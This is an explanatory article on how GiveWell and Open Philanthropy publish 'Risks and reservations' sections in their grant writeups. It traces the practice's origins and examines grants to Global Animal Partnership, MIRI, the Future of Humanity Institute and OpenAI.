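# "Risks and reservations" sections in GiveWell and Open Philanthropy writeups

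## How GiveWell came to publish its doubts, and how the practice spread

Many of the public pages where GiveWell and Open Philanthropy explain their grants have a section headed "Risks and reservations", where the funder lists its main doubts about a grant it is making anyway. GiveWell is an American nonprofit that researches charities in global health and development and recommends the best of them to donors. It keeps a short list of "top charities" whose programmes have strong evidence. Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell as a project called GiveWell Labs, later became a separate organisation, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It is a large grantmaker and a major funder of AI safety work. Much of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

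### The parts of a grant page

The funders call a page of this kind a writeup. In a 2016 writeup that has all the usual parts, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 over two years for Global Animal Partnership (GAP), which certifies farms on a five-step scale based on how they treat their animals. According to a line at the top, GAP's staff reviewed the page before publication.

The writeup begins with background on why welfare labels matter and on GAP, which had five staff and covered 290 million animals a year, about one in thirty of the farm animals slaughtered in the United States. It then describes the grant. Open Philanthropy had asked GAP's director, Anne Malleau, for budgets at $300,000, $500,000 and $1 million. It preferred the $500,000 budget and worked with her to move money away from a few items that looked unlikely to achieve much. The final version put $235,000 into business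 development, $137,000 into help for producers and closer oversight of auditors, and $128,000 into new standards and a scientific advisory board.

The case for the grant rests on GAP's scale, Malleau's leadership, and a design that lets industrial producers start at a low step and move up. Open Philanthropy also compared GAP with three rival labels. It divided the number of animals GAP covered by GAP's budget and got about 580 animals certified per dollar. Open Philanthropy called this impressive, but did not know how much GAP had improved those animals' lives and how much it had merely certified farms that were already better.

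Five reservations follow:

- GAP had tried several times to expand beyond the grocery chain Whole Foods Market, without success.
- Stricter standards might drive producers away. When GAP raised its standards for pigs, many of its entry-level pork producers switched to a competing label that required less space.
- Whole Foods might cut its support once the grant arrived, so that the new money would only replace the old.
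- GAP's outside auditors had sometimes failed to enforce its standards, and many of its chickens and turkeys lived in conditions only slightly better than ordinary factory farming.
- Open Philanthropy might lose standing among animal advocates, some of whom accused GAP of "humane-washing".

Open Philanthropy answers each doubt, some more convincingly than others. It attributed little of the grant's expected value to rapid growth because GAP had failed to expand before. To address the trouble with auditors, the budget included an internal auditor to check the outside firms' work. On the risk of losing Whole Foods' support, Open Philanthropy relied mostly on reassurance from Malleau, who cited a three-year service agreement that she thought the company was very unlikely to break. It counted the reputational risk in the grant's favour, because controversy had scared off other donors and its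 own support might therefore be worth more. Turning a doubt into an argument for the grant warrants caution, though a charity that other donors avoid does gain more from one extra donor.

The page ends with plans for follow-up (a conversation every three to six months and a fuller evaluation near the end of the grant) and an account of the investigation. A philanthropist with ties to GAP had suggested the grant. The programme officer, Lewis Bollard, then spoke to Malleau, two GAP board members and several others.

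### From a complaint about foundations to a rule for GiveWell

The practice grew out of a complaint that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made on its blog in 2007. He wrote that large foundations made multimillion-dollar decisions while keeping their data and reasoning confidential, which he called "mind-blowing arrogance". He argued that choosing where to give involves so many judgement calls that even Bill Gates would gain from outside perspectives. On this view, a funder publishes its reasoning so that outsiders can find the mistakes in it.

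By December 2011 GiveWell was publishing doubts about its own recommendations. In *Dissenting opinions on our top charities*, its other co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, set out the case against the two charities it then ranked highest. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bednets, and trials had shown that nets reduce child deaths. But in one of those trials researchers had visited homes at five in the morning to check that people were using the nets, and in another they had hung the nets themselves. The charity did nothing comparable. The other recommendation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, supports deworming, and the evidence that deworming changes children's later lives rested on two papers. Hassenfeld said that a single large trial, registered in advance, would shift his view if it found no significant effect on development. He also rejected the idea that a charity evaluator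 should hide its concerns to keep people giving.

A reader commented that all giving is a gamble and that these looked like good gambles. GiveWell's *The risks of giving* (2011) agreed, and added that donors to its top charities run an extra risk of learning that their gift failed, because donors to most charities never learn what happened to their money. GiveWell had already published setbacks at VillageReach, the first charity to which it had directed significant funding, and one with only a single successful pilot project behind it. The post claimed that publishing such results gave GiveWell better incentives than any other funder, because a problem it overlooked would later embarrass it in public.

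The 2007 argument holds only if outsiders send in good criticism, and Karnofsky later lost much of his faith that they would. By 2017 he struggled to think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had raised an important new point and changed a view. The useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people. The 2011 argument doesn't require good criticism from outsiders, because it relies on the funder's own wish to avoid embarrassment. But that wish disciplines the funder only if it later reports on the doubts it listed.

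GiveWell applied the same rule to its own conduct by keeping a public page of its mistakes. The page, last updated in November 2025, lists eleven major issues and about thirty smaller ones going back to 2006. It is meant for mistakes that were preventable, may have affected decisions and led to meaningful changes. GiveWell tries above all to include those that might make a donor reconsider, and leaves out missteps that mainly reduced its productivity or growth. The entries include overaggressive marketing in December 2007, spreadsheet errors that sent extra money to one top charity in 2018, and a tone on the blog that overstated GiveWell's confidence that some celebrated charities did poor work.

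### The heading takes shape

Good Ventures wrote about its "reservations" before "Risks and reservations" became a section heading. Its *Year-End Grants to GiveWell’s Top Charities* (2012) announced $2 million for three charities and promised to share reservations about each, which it called unusual for a funder to do publicly. Good Ventures was concerned that the Against Malaria Foundation had enough money for a million more nets than it had partners to distribute. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative received the smallest grant, and Good Ventures worried that the evidence for deworming was thinner and that the charity was less able to explain what it was doing. About GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households, it said only that nets were more cost-effective.

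Early pages for what became Open Philanthropy used various labels for their sections on doubts. In July 2014 GiveWell (2014) published a long review of a criminal justice project at the Pew Charitable Trusts, with a section called "Open questions". Two months later, GiveWell's *CPD Full Employment Campaign Grant* (2014) gave four "reasons for concern" about a campaign by the Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive organising group, to make the Federal Reserve give more weight to unemployment. GiveWell might be wrong about the economics, and a successful campaign might weaken the central bank's independence. The campaigners were also reluctant to publish their plans because they feared organised opposition, and they might spend the money on ends that GiveWell thought harmful.

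GiveWell was using the heading "Risks and reservations about this grant" by August 2015, the date of its writeup *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The grant added $1,186,000 to a competition for AI safety research funded by Elon Musk and administered by the institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit. GiveWell wrote under the heading that the main risk was that the research might not contribute usefully to AI safety. It added that attention to the field could provoke counterproductive regulation, and that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere.

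GiveWell then gave a longer and blunter list of problems in working with the institute. There were significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's estimate had implied. Finalists had heard that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance, which may have led some strong applicants to withdraw. GiveWell's doubts about the grant's future were brief and general. Its sharpest criticism on the page was about a competition that had already ended, and it did not think these problems mattered much for the grant from then on.

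### How a doubt gets into print

*Challenges of Transparency* (Karnofsky, 2014) describes how reservations are reviewed before publication. For most public pages, a colleague who had no part in the writing checks that each statement in the draft has adequate support. The draft then goes to the grantee for comment. Some drafts led to weeks or even months of discussion and negotiation.

Grantees could take back non-public information. A candidate for top charity status could pull out even after seeing the draft review, and GiveWell would then publish only a note that the organisation had declined to participate. GiveWell was also reluctant to publish a writeup that made a grantee highly uncomfortable. It would rework the language until the page conveyed the important parts of its view and the grantee was less worried that it would mislead readers. Karnofsky's reason was that good organisations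 would stay away if working with GiveWell became dangerous.

The process catches errors. Karnofsky reported that grantees often corrected GiveWell on key points, and he counted much of the time spent as checking GiveWell's thinking rather than publicising it. The process also creates pressure to soften criticism, because GiveWell must negotiate any doubt the grantee dislikes, and the grantee wants a favourable page. Readers cannot see which doubts were dropped. The right to withdraw skews the record further, because charities are more likely to use it when they have more to fear from a review.

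The evidence on how strong the pressure is is mixed. Pew reviewed the draft about its project, though GiveWell noted on the page that "the final product is ours". Open Philanthropy and Pew agreed on a review process for later updates that was so laborious that they also agreed to limit how often updates would appear. The public version of the Center for Popular Democracy's proposal had significant redactions and, by GiveWell's account, a less openly progressive tone than the private version.

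Some pages still included unwelcome facts after grantees had reviewed them. GiveWell's *New Incentives — General Support (2014)* concerned a $100,000 grant to a start-up that paid HIV-positive pregnant women in Nigeria to take steps that protect their babies from infection. GiveWell asked New Incentives to approve the page, which nonetheless reported that only 8 of the 33 women who should have given birth by then had collected their second payment, and that GiveWell had little idea why the others had dropped out. It also reported that nine of 166 women said they had bribed bank staff. New Incentives published a response, which the page linked to. Staff at the Future of Life Institute had also seen the criticism of the institute before publication. Review by the grantee therefore does not reliably remove embarrassing material, at least when the funder has firm figures or first-hand experience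 to support it. A grantee could much more easily persuade a funder to drop a vague worry about a leader's judgement.

The process is also slow. The New Incentives page appeared in July 2015 and described the organisation as of December 2014. In November 2025, GiveWell still had 22 grant pages unpublished more than three months after approval, eight of them more than six months after. It now requires researchers to have a first draft of the page ready when they ask for approval. The change was meant to save time, but it also means that GiveWell's doubts should be written down before the decision, when they can still affect it.

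### A cheaper version for other writers

In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy turned these habits into general advice. Reasoning transparency means writing so that a reader can tell how confident the author is in each claim, and why. Muehlhauser started from the question readers bring to any analysis, which is how they should change their views in response to it.

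Muehlhauser's model was GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation. It had 125 endnotes, a source or other stated basis for nearly every substantive claim, archived copies of most sources, and a list of open questions. He called this "extreme" and thought it probably wasn't worth the effort for most analysts. He recommended three easier habits: opening with a summary that links to the details, showing which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and saying how confident you are in the major claims and what supports them.

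Short phrases express much of the doubt in these writeups. In one report on sleep, Muehlhauser wrote that a measuring device "supposedly" agreed well with the standard laboratory method, and added that he had not checked. He warned that his cost estimates for new research came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. Where a claim deserved more effort, he used numbers, such as 70% confidence that he had missed fewer than five relevant reviews of a particular kind.

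This advice is to state uncertainty next to the claim it affects, while a "Risks and reservations" section gathers the doubts in one place, after the case for the grant. The separate section is easier to find, but it is also easier to write without revising the argument above it, and a plain list doesn't show which doubt could undermine the whole grant. The doubts are ranked in the better writeups, such as GiveWell's on the Future of Life Institute.

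According to the EA Forum's *Transparency* entry, GiveWell pioneered the public mistakes page, and the Centre for Effective Altruism and the blogger Scott Alexander later adopted it. (The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) Good Ventures was already listing its reservations in 2012. But Good Ventures worked in partnership with GiveWell, and the other two belong to the same movement, so these examples show the practice spreading among people and organisations with close ties. Even among them it did not grow steadily, since Open Philanthropy decided in 2016 to write less about individual grants.

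### Three questions to put to a reservation

A list of doubts can be useless even if it is sincere and well written. Critics suspect ritual hedging, in which a funder lists doubts because the form calls for them, even though they affect neither the decision nor any later check. Neither GiveWell nor Open Philanthropy provided a test for telling ritual hedging from useful doubts, but three questions help a lot.

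One test of a reservation is whether it is specific enough to turn out wrong. The worry that producers would leave GAP when it raised its standards for chickens easily meets this test, since anyone with the membership figures could see whether they left. The worry that AI safety research may prove useless is barely specific enough, as GiveWell acknowledged when it wrote that it did not expect to be able to say with confidence how successful the funded projects were.

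Some doubts changed the amount or terms of a grant. The Center for Popular Democracy wanted about $1 million for its campaign. GiveWell was "unusually uncertain", so it settled on $100,000, enough to help the campaign start and to follow it closely, and postponed the decision about a larger share. In the GAP grant, doubt about enforcement helped shape the budget, but the fear that Whole Foods would withdraw had no visible effect on the terms. A doubt with no visible effect may still have been considered and judged too small to matter, but readers can't confirm that.

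Open Philanthropy has publicly followed up on some of its grants. In July 2014 it began funding a $1,490,504 pilot project to bring 100 Haitian workers to the United States on seasonal farm visas, hoping that they would earn about $1 million more in the first year. It later reported that the project had fallen well short of this goal, and the grantee, the International Organization for Migration, published a response. Open Philanthropy's *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017) likewise explained why it had not renewed its $3 million grant to Pew. The 2011 argument relied on checks of this kind, but they are much rarer than lists of doubts because they require a second investigation, often years after the grant was made.

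## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute grants, 2016 and 2017: doubts that set the size of a grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) a third of the yearly sum it had considered, mainly because it doubted the value of MIRI's research. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, does mathematics and computer science research meant to keep advanced AI from causing harm. Its "Agent Foundations" research looked for a principled theory of how any reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, because MIRI thought engineers without such a theory would make dangerous mistakes when designing a very capable AI.

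### A review of five papers

Open Philanthropy's staff had been talking to MIRI for years and still found its work hard to judge. MIRI was outside academia, and few people clearly had the background to assess its work. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for five noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about reflective reasoning, in which a program reasons about programs like itself.

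Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, on "logical induction", had not yet been written up, and MIRI wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Staff and advisors then met for a full day to discuss their impressions.

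Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, and that its Agent Foundations agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It held the second view tentatively, because some advisors thought versions of the agenda could be very valuable if pursued well. Its advisors broadly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Reviewers mostly found the papers nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

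The paper on reflective reasoning did much better. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One advisor thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but was still "really unexcited about this as safety research". The advisor's objection was about relevance. They expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and doubted that a problem about formal proofs would affect them.

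MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion with its researchers. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), gave one paper on logical uncertainty a 20% chance of a "good" outside review and another 8%. His forecasts held up fairly well, though he had given the admired paper on reflective reasoning just a 10% chance. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result of the 8% paper incorrect. An outside reviewer found several problems in its proofs and wrote that they were probably fixable but left the results unestablished. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

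If MIRI's prediction was right, the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose good work has an 80% chance of a lukewarm review and poor work a 90% chance. Someone who thought the work was 50% likely to be good should lower that only to 47% after a lukewarm review. But a group doing poor work could make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having. Dewey's 100 hours were closer to the extended exchange that MIRI thought reviewers needed, and he remained unconvinced too.

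### The four reservations

Under "Risks and reservations", Open Philanthropy described one doubt it called major. It had put a great deal of effort into understanding the case for MIRI's technical research, which was MIRI's core work, and was still not persuaded of the research's value. A reservation should first of all be specific enough that it could be shown to be wrong. The published reviews made this one specific enough, because readers could compare the reviews with the papers and dispute the verdict.

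Open Philanthropy also doubted that MIRI would add much through its new machine learning agenda, announced in May 2016, because MIRI might have less of an advantage over other researchers in that area. It also worried that MIRI had limited contact with mainstream academia and, apart from one recent hire, Jessica Taylor, very little hands-on experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy expected safety research to work best when closely tied to the most advanced machine learning. MIRI's later hires and publications would show whether it had closed these gaps.

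Open Philanthropy's remaining reservation was about MIRI's behaviour. It thought that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, which is how to build AI systems whose goals match human values. Some had become reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by staff, and thought more harm of this kind was possible. The criticism was blunt, even though MIRI's staff had reviewed the page. But Open Philanthropy gave no examples, so an outsider could not check the charge or tell later whether MIRI had improved.

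### How the doubts became a sum of money

If Open Philanthropy had wanted MIRI to grow as fast as possible, it would have recommended about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. That would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected this option mainly because of its doubts about Agent Foundations.

Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give MIRI something. Its own assessment might be wrong, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. MIRI had been writing in depth about the value alignment problem since at least 2001, when few others paid attention to it, and the advisors generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for that. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started. A lesser reason was that MIRI's senior staff deserved compensation for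 the time they had spent on the review.

These considerations did not determine the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend anything from $0 to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 because that would best signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet its full needs. The sum was similar to what it expected to give good academics in the field. Open Philanthropy clarified that the similar amount did not mean it valued MIRI's research alone as highly as theirs, because part of the value lay in MIRI's other contributions.

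Later in 2016, in Open Philanthropy's suggestions for individual donors, Dewey called the size of the grant "fairly arbitrary". He still listed MIRI as a reasonably strong option, and advised donors not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as decisive evidence. Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation, mentioned an internal debate about how cautious to be with such grants, and said he tended to favour larger ones than his colleagues did.

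The major reservation therefore had a large and visible effect on the decision. The other three had no visible effect, since Open Philanthropy announced no conditions about hiring, academic contacts or conduct. It said it would probably renew the grant after a year, but that after two years it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

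### What readers did with the page

MIRI (2016) told its supporters that the reviews were "generally negative" and that the grant was not a full endorsement. It called the criticisms reasonable, but thought the reviewers had underrated two of the papers on logical uncertainty. Soares explained that one paper gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of claims known to be mutually exclusive never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of π will think a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The simplest methods for these two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, the result that no outside reviewer had seen.

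A commenter on MIRI's fundraising post that October thought the page was more damning than MIRI had admitted. The commenter argued that if MIRI could not convince Dewey, who had worked with it before, it was unlikely to persuade the wider field. The commenter also thought weak research explained the reviews better than poor communication did, and bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable.

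Soares replied that he had explained the agenda badly to Dewey until late in the process, and that the papers had probably been a poor fit for outside review. MIRI had submitted another paper that it thought academics would like better, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. The comparison with a graduate student is therefore weaker as a judgement on MIRI as a whole, since it covered a small selection of work that Open Philanthropy had deliberately weighted towards newer staff.

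The exchange also raised the possibility that the signal had discouraged other donors. Open Philanthropy had expected its $500,000 to come on top of the $1.6–2 million that MIRI projected from other sources for 2016. With four days of the autumn fundraiser left, Soares reported only about $1.02 million from those sources. He worried that donors expected Open Philanthropy to take care of MIRI, or believed it wanted them to cut back. The commenter suspected that a mixed review from a respected funder had made them less enthusiastic. Neither had evidence about donors' motives, but under either explanation, the grant would have partly replaced other money.

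At least one donor read the review and gave to MIRI for the first time. This donor somewhat agreed with Open Philanthropy and was not convinced by MIRI's agenda, but found the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair", since framing a new problem well can be valuable even when the theorems that follow are easy to prove. One of the reviewers replied that the reviewers had also assessed whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems they were meant to address, and the donor accepted that this was a significant part of the reviews. The donor gave mostly because money was flowing into safety research based on machine learning, while MIRI had missed its fundraising target and was pursuing an approach that might otherwise be neglected. The donor treated the review as one piece of evidence among several, as Dewey had hoped people would.

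### The missing reasons

The 2016 page gave Open Philanthropy's conclusions about Agent Foundations but not the detailed reasoning behind them, which Open Philanthropy planned to add later. Dewey published his own reasons in 2017, before MIRI announced its next grant.

He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms describing an AI system had helped anyone design a working system or fix its problems. MIRI's approach also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. For these reasons he put the chance at about 20% that the research, if it matured while little other alignment work took place, would significantly help people build safe advanced AI. He lowered this estimate to about 10% after considering alternatives. Researchers might train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and if that succeeded, MIRI's theory would have little to add.

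Dewey took seriously the objection that outsiders might overlook good work because MIRI wrote in an unfamiliar style. He believed this had happened with MIRI's work on decision theory, which he considered a significant advance that few philosophers had taken up. He thought it was less likely here, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and the advisors knew MIRI's concerns well.

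Soares attributed most of the disagreement to two other beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisors about making AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. More reviews of individual papers would do little to settle either point.

Dewey thought a 10% chance of significant help was enough reason to fund some of this research, especially as few others would. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this work, and he was ambivalent about funding it to do more. His post included the numbers and arguments readers needed to dispute the major reservation.

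### Larger grants, shorter pages

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explained that the money would cover half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, on condition that other donors supplied the other half.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the renewal came sooner than expected largely because of one very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. Its advisors' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the research on balance, but it now saw a much more robust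 case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

A funder can be sceptical and still make a larger grant, since a small chance of a very large benefit can justify the cost. But this is a less demanding standard than the one Open Philanthropy set in 2016, when it asked for a case that was easier to evaluate. Outsiders could not evaluate the 2017 case at all. A reader who asked about it reported being told that Open Philanthropy did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. In 2016 it had at least published anonymised reviews.

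The other reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants for AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had held back partly because there were few other grants to compare with MIRI's.

The commenter conceded the bet, and the $1,000 went to MIRI at the winner's request.

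The 2017 page revisited the major reservation but had no section on risks, and it left out the machine learning agenda, MIRI's academic contacts and how MIRI communicated. Open Philanthropy's decision in September 2016 to write less about individual grants may explain some of this. The later pages are even shorter. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) announced $2,652,500 over two years. Its only mention of the old doubts was half a sentence saying that the funder saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in past writeups. Open Philanthropy repeated that wording in 2020 for a grant of $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year for two years, almost nine times the yearly amount in 2016. This was roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets, although Open Philanthropy usually preferred to provide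 no more than half.

A committee of staff and outside advisors set the 2019 and 2020 amounts. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, and the funder averaged the votes. The average can reflect members' doubts, but a reader cannot tell from it which doubts lowered the figure or whether anyone still held them. Open Philanthropy admitted that it struggled to understand these grantees well enough to oversee them properly, and that donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. The 2016 page may have encouraged that mistake about MIRI, because it documented an unusually deep investigation and the later pages referred readers back to it.

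## Two AI grants of March 2017: the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI

Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published in-depth pages on most of its grants, including its "hopes for and reservations about" each one. It made exceptions when the writing would take too long or when a grantee disliked what Open Philanthropy wanted to share. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy would now write in detail only about some grants, mainly those that were representative of its thinking or interesting to others. For most of the rest, it would publish little more than the date, amount and recipient.

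### Why detailed pages became the exception

Karnofsky explained that the case for a grant increasingly rested on long conversations with experts, which Open Philanthropy could not easily reproduce. Earlier that year he had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk deserved funding, and they still gave only a broad outline. Because outsiders could not see the full case, few sent useful criticism. Publishing could also do harm in contested fields, where opponents might learn a grantee's plans or harass staff. Writing about AI could make Open Philanthropy look alarmist to some people and technology-obsessed to others.

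Open Philanthropy had also changed how it produced the pages. Programme officers used to write one document that recommended a grant to their colleagues and explained it to the public. By 2016 they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff prepared the public page. This saved the programme officers time, but it made published doubts harder to interpret, because a page could now leave out a doubt that had mattered internally or include one that had played no part in the decision.

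Karnofsky still thought that GiveWell, which asks the public to follow its recommendations, should explain them almost completely. Open Philanthropy mainly advised donors who could question its staff directly.

In 2017 he defended the change to critics within effective altruism, arguing that careless public writing could damage relations with the few well-informed people who sent the best criticism. He conceded that Open Philanthropy might also have valued public debate more when it was an outsider short of information than once it could get answers privately. He thought this less flattering explanation was part of the truth, but a smaller part.

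Several commenters replied that he was mostly counting the benefits to Open Philanthropy. One compared Open Philanthropy to academics, who publish partly to spread knowledge. Readers learn more from a funder as it becomes more expert, even though it learns less from them. Another said Open Philanthropy's work had saved them months of research. These are good reasons to publish, but the commenters' examples were reports on whole subjects and notes of conversations with experts, which Open Philanthropy still planned to publish. They said less about the value of a page on each grant.

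### Four doubts about the Future of Humanity Institute

Six months after the change, Open Philanthropy published long pages on two AI grants in the same month. The smaller grant went to the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at the University of Oxford that studied threats to humanity's survival. Its founder and director was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had drawn wide attention to the risks of AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), most of the $1,995,425 grant would go into the institute's reserves, so it could make job offers without waiting for other grants.

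Open Philanthropy listed four concerns under "Risks and reservations":

- Junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior figure who could help them choose and carry out projects.
- Much of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom, who already had funding and gave junior staff little guidance. Extra money might therefore produce much less than a proportional increase in good work.
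- The institute had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy.
- Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, which could hurt its credibility or cause it to miss important points.

Open Philanthropy softened the second concern by adding that Bostrom had deliberately chosen what to focus on, and the fourth by saying that new hires should help. None of the four concerns visibly affected the terms. The institute planned to spend the money left over from its reserves on new junior staff, even though Open Philanthropy thought its junior staff lacked guidance. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later what the new staff had produced, but its follow-up questions did not mention supervision.

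### How the doubts compare with the institute's closure

Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. The fullest accounts rely heavily on people who worked there. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is by one of its longest-serving researchers, who warned that his history was not unbiased. For *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), the journalist Tom Ough interviewed many former staff, but the university gave him only a general statement.

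The institute soon gained the policy experience it had lacked. According to Sandberg, its staff appeared before the British parliament, advised the office of the UN Secretary-General and helped write a report on the United Kingdom's resilience to extreme risks. Its AI governance programme, which the 2017 grant helped fund, became its largest team under Allan Dafoe and later a successful independent organisation. The programme's success is also evidence against the fear that extra money would achieve little because the institute depended so much on Bostrom.

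Open Philanthropy's optimism about technical skill also held up. Ough credits one of the institute's researchers and two of its junior scholars with helping to create a test of AI truthfulness that major developers still used in 2024.

The concerns about supervision and Bostrom's attention most closely matched the institute's later troubles. Sandberg admitted that the institute's informal structure could not survive growth, and that the institute "somewhat failed" to replace it gracefully. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for early-career researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter he showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university.

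Open Philanthropy had worried that this style of leadership would limit the institute's research. The style did more damage to the institute's relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, a risk that was not among the four concerns. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". According to Bostrom, the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

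People disagree about who was at fault. Former staff told Ough that the faculty was trying to throttle their work, and calculated that processing one small grant had taken 308 emails. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator in the institute's earlier years, wrote that it had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". A more conventional institute in the same faculty survived. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Open Philanthropy could probably have discovered the problem in 2017 by asking the institute's administrators. It had treated money as the main obstacle to hiring, but the institute later had trouble getting permission to hire.

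In July 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded the institute up to £13.4 million over three years, about eight times the 2017 grant, but wrote far less about this award. Its *Future of Humanity Institute* page for the award has no list of doubts. According to the page, though, part of the money was conditional on successful hiring. This was a useful safeguard, since Sandberg reports that the institute never spent a large part of the award because of the faculty's limits on hiring. The condition probably reflected a doubt about hiring, but Open Philanthropy did not explain it.

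In May 2020 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the "basic pros and cons" of a further grant much as it had in past writeups, the same formula it used for MIRI. The 2018 page lists no cons, so readers have to go back to the 2017 list to find them.

### The doubts on the OpenAI page

The larger grant in March 2017 went to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old and now one of the world's leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, about 15 times what it gave the Future of Humanity Institute that month. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly for this partnership, though it also thought funding OpenAI was "likely beneficial on its own".

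The OpenAI grant page has no "Risks and reservations" section. Open Philanthropy chose to write about this grant at length because of its size and unusual structure, and it included such a section for the Future of Humanity Institute grant the same month, so its new openness policy does not explain the omission.

Open Philanthropy expresses some doubts elsewhere on the page. OpenAI had originally stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought broad distribution might reduce the risks, but might increase them if it became important to keep some breakthroughs secure. It believed OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view and knew of no remaining clear disagreement, but would not be surprised if new ones arose. It counted the two organisations' different starting assumptions in the grant's favour, because it thought they would lead to productive discussion.

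A short section near the end discloses personal relationships. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy did not discuss how these ties might affect its judgement. It had relied largely on its technical advisors' views in identifying OpenAI and its rival DeepMind as the most suitable partners, though it had also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. The advisors' role is described in a separate passage, so a reader has to connect the two to notice the conflict of interest.

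Open Philanthropy expected readers to ask why the grant was so large, and said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its thinking in full. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if AI transformed the world within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, and a funder with close ties to it could respond to events that nobody could predict in 2017. Open Philanthropy showed good foresight about OpenAI's importance, but that importance would also make any harm from the grant more serious. Open Philanthropy did not consider anywhere on the page whether its money or endorsement might speed up the development of dangerous AI.

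### Whether the grant sped up AI

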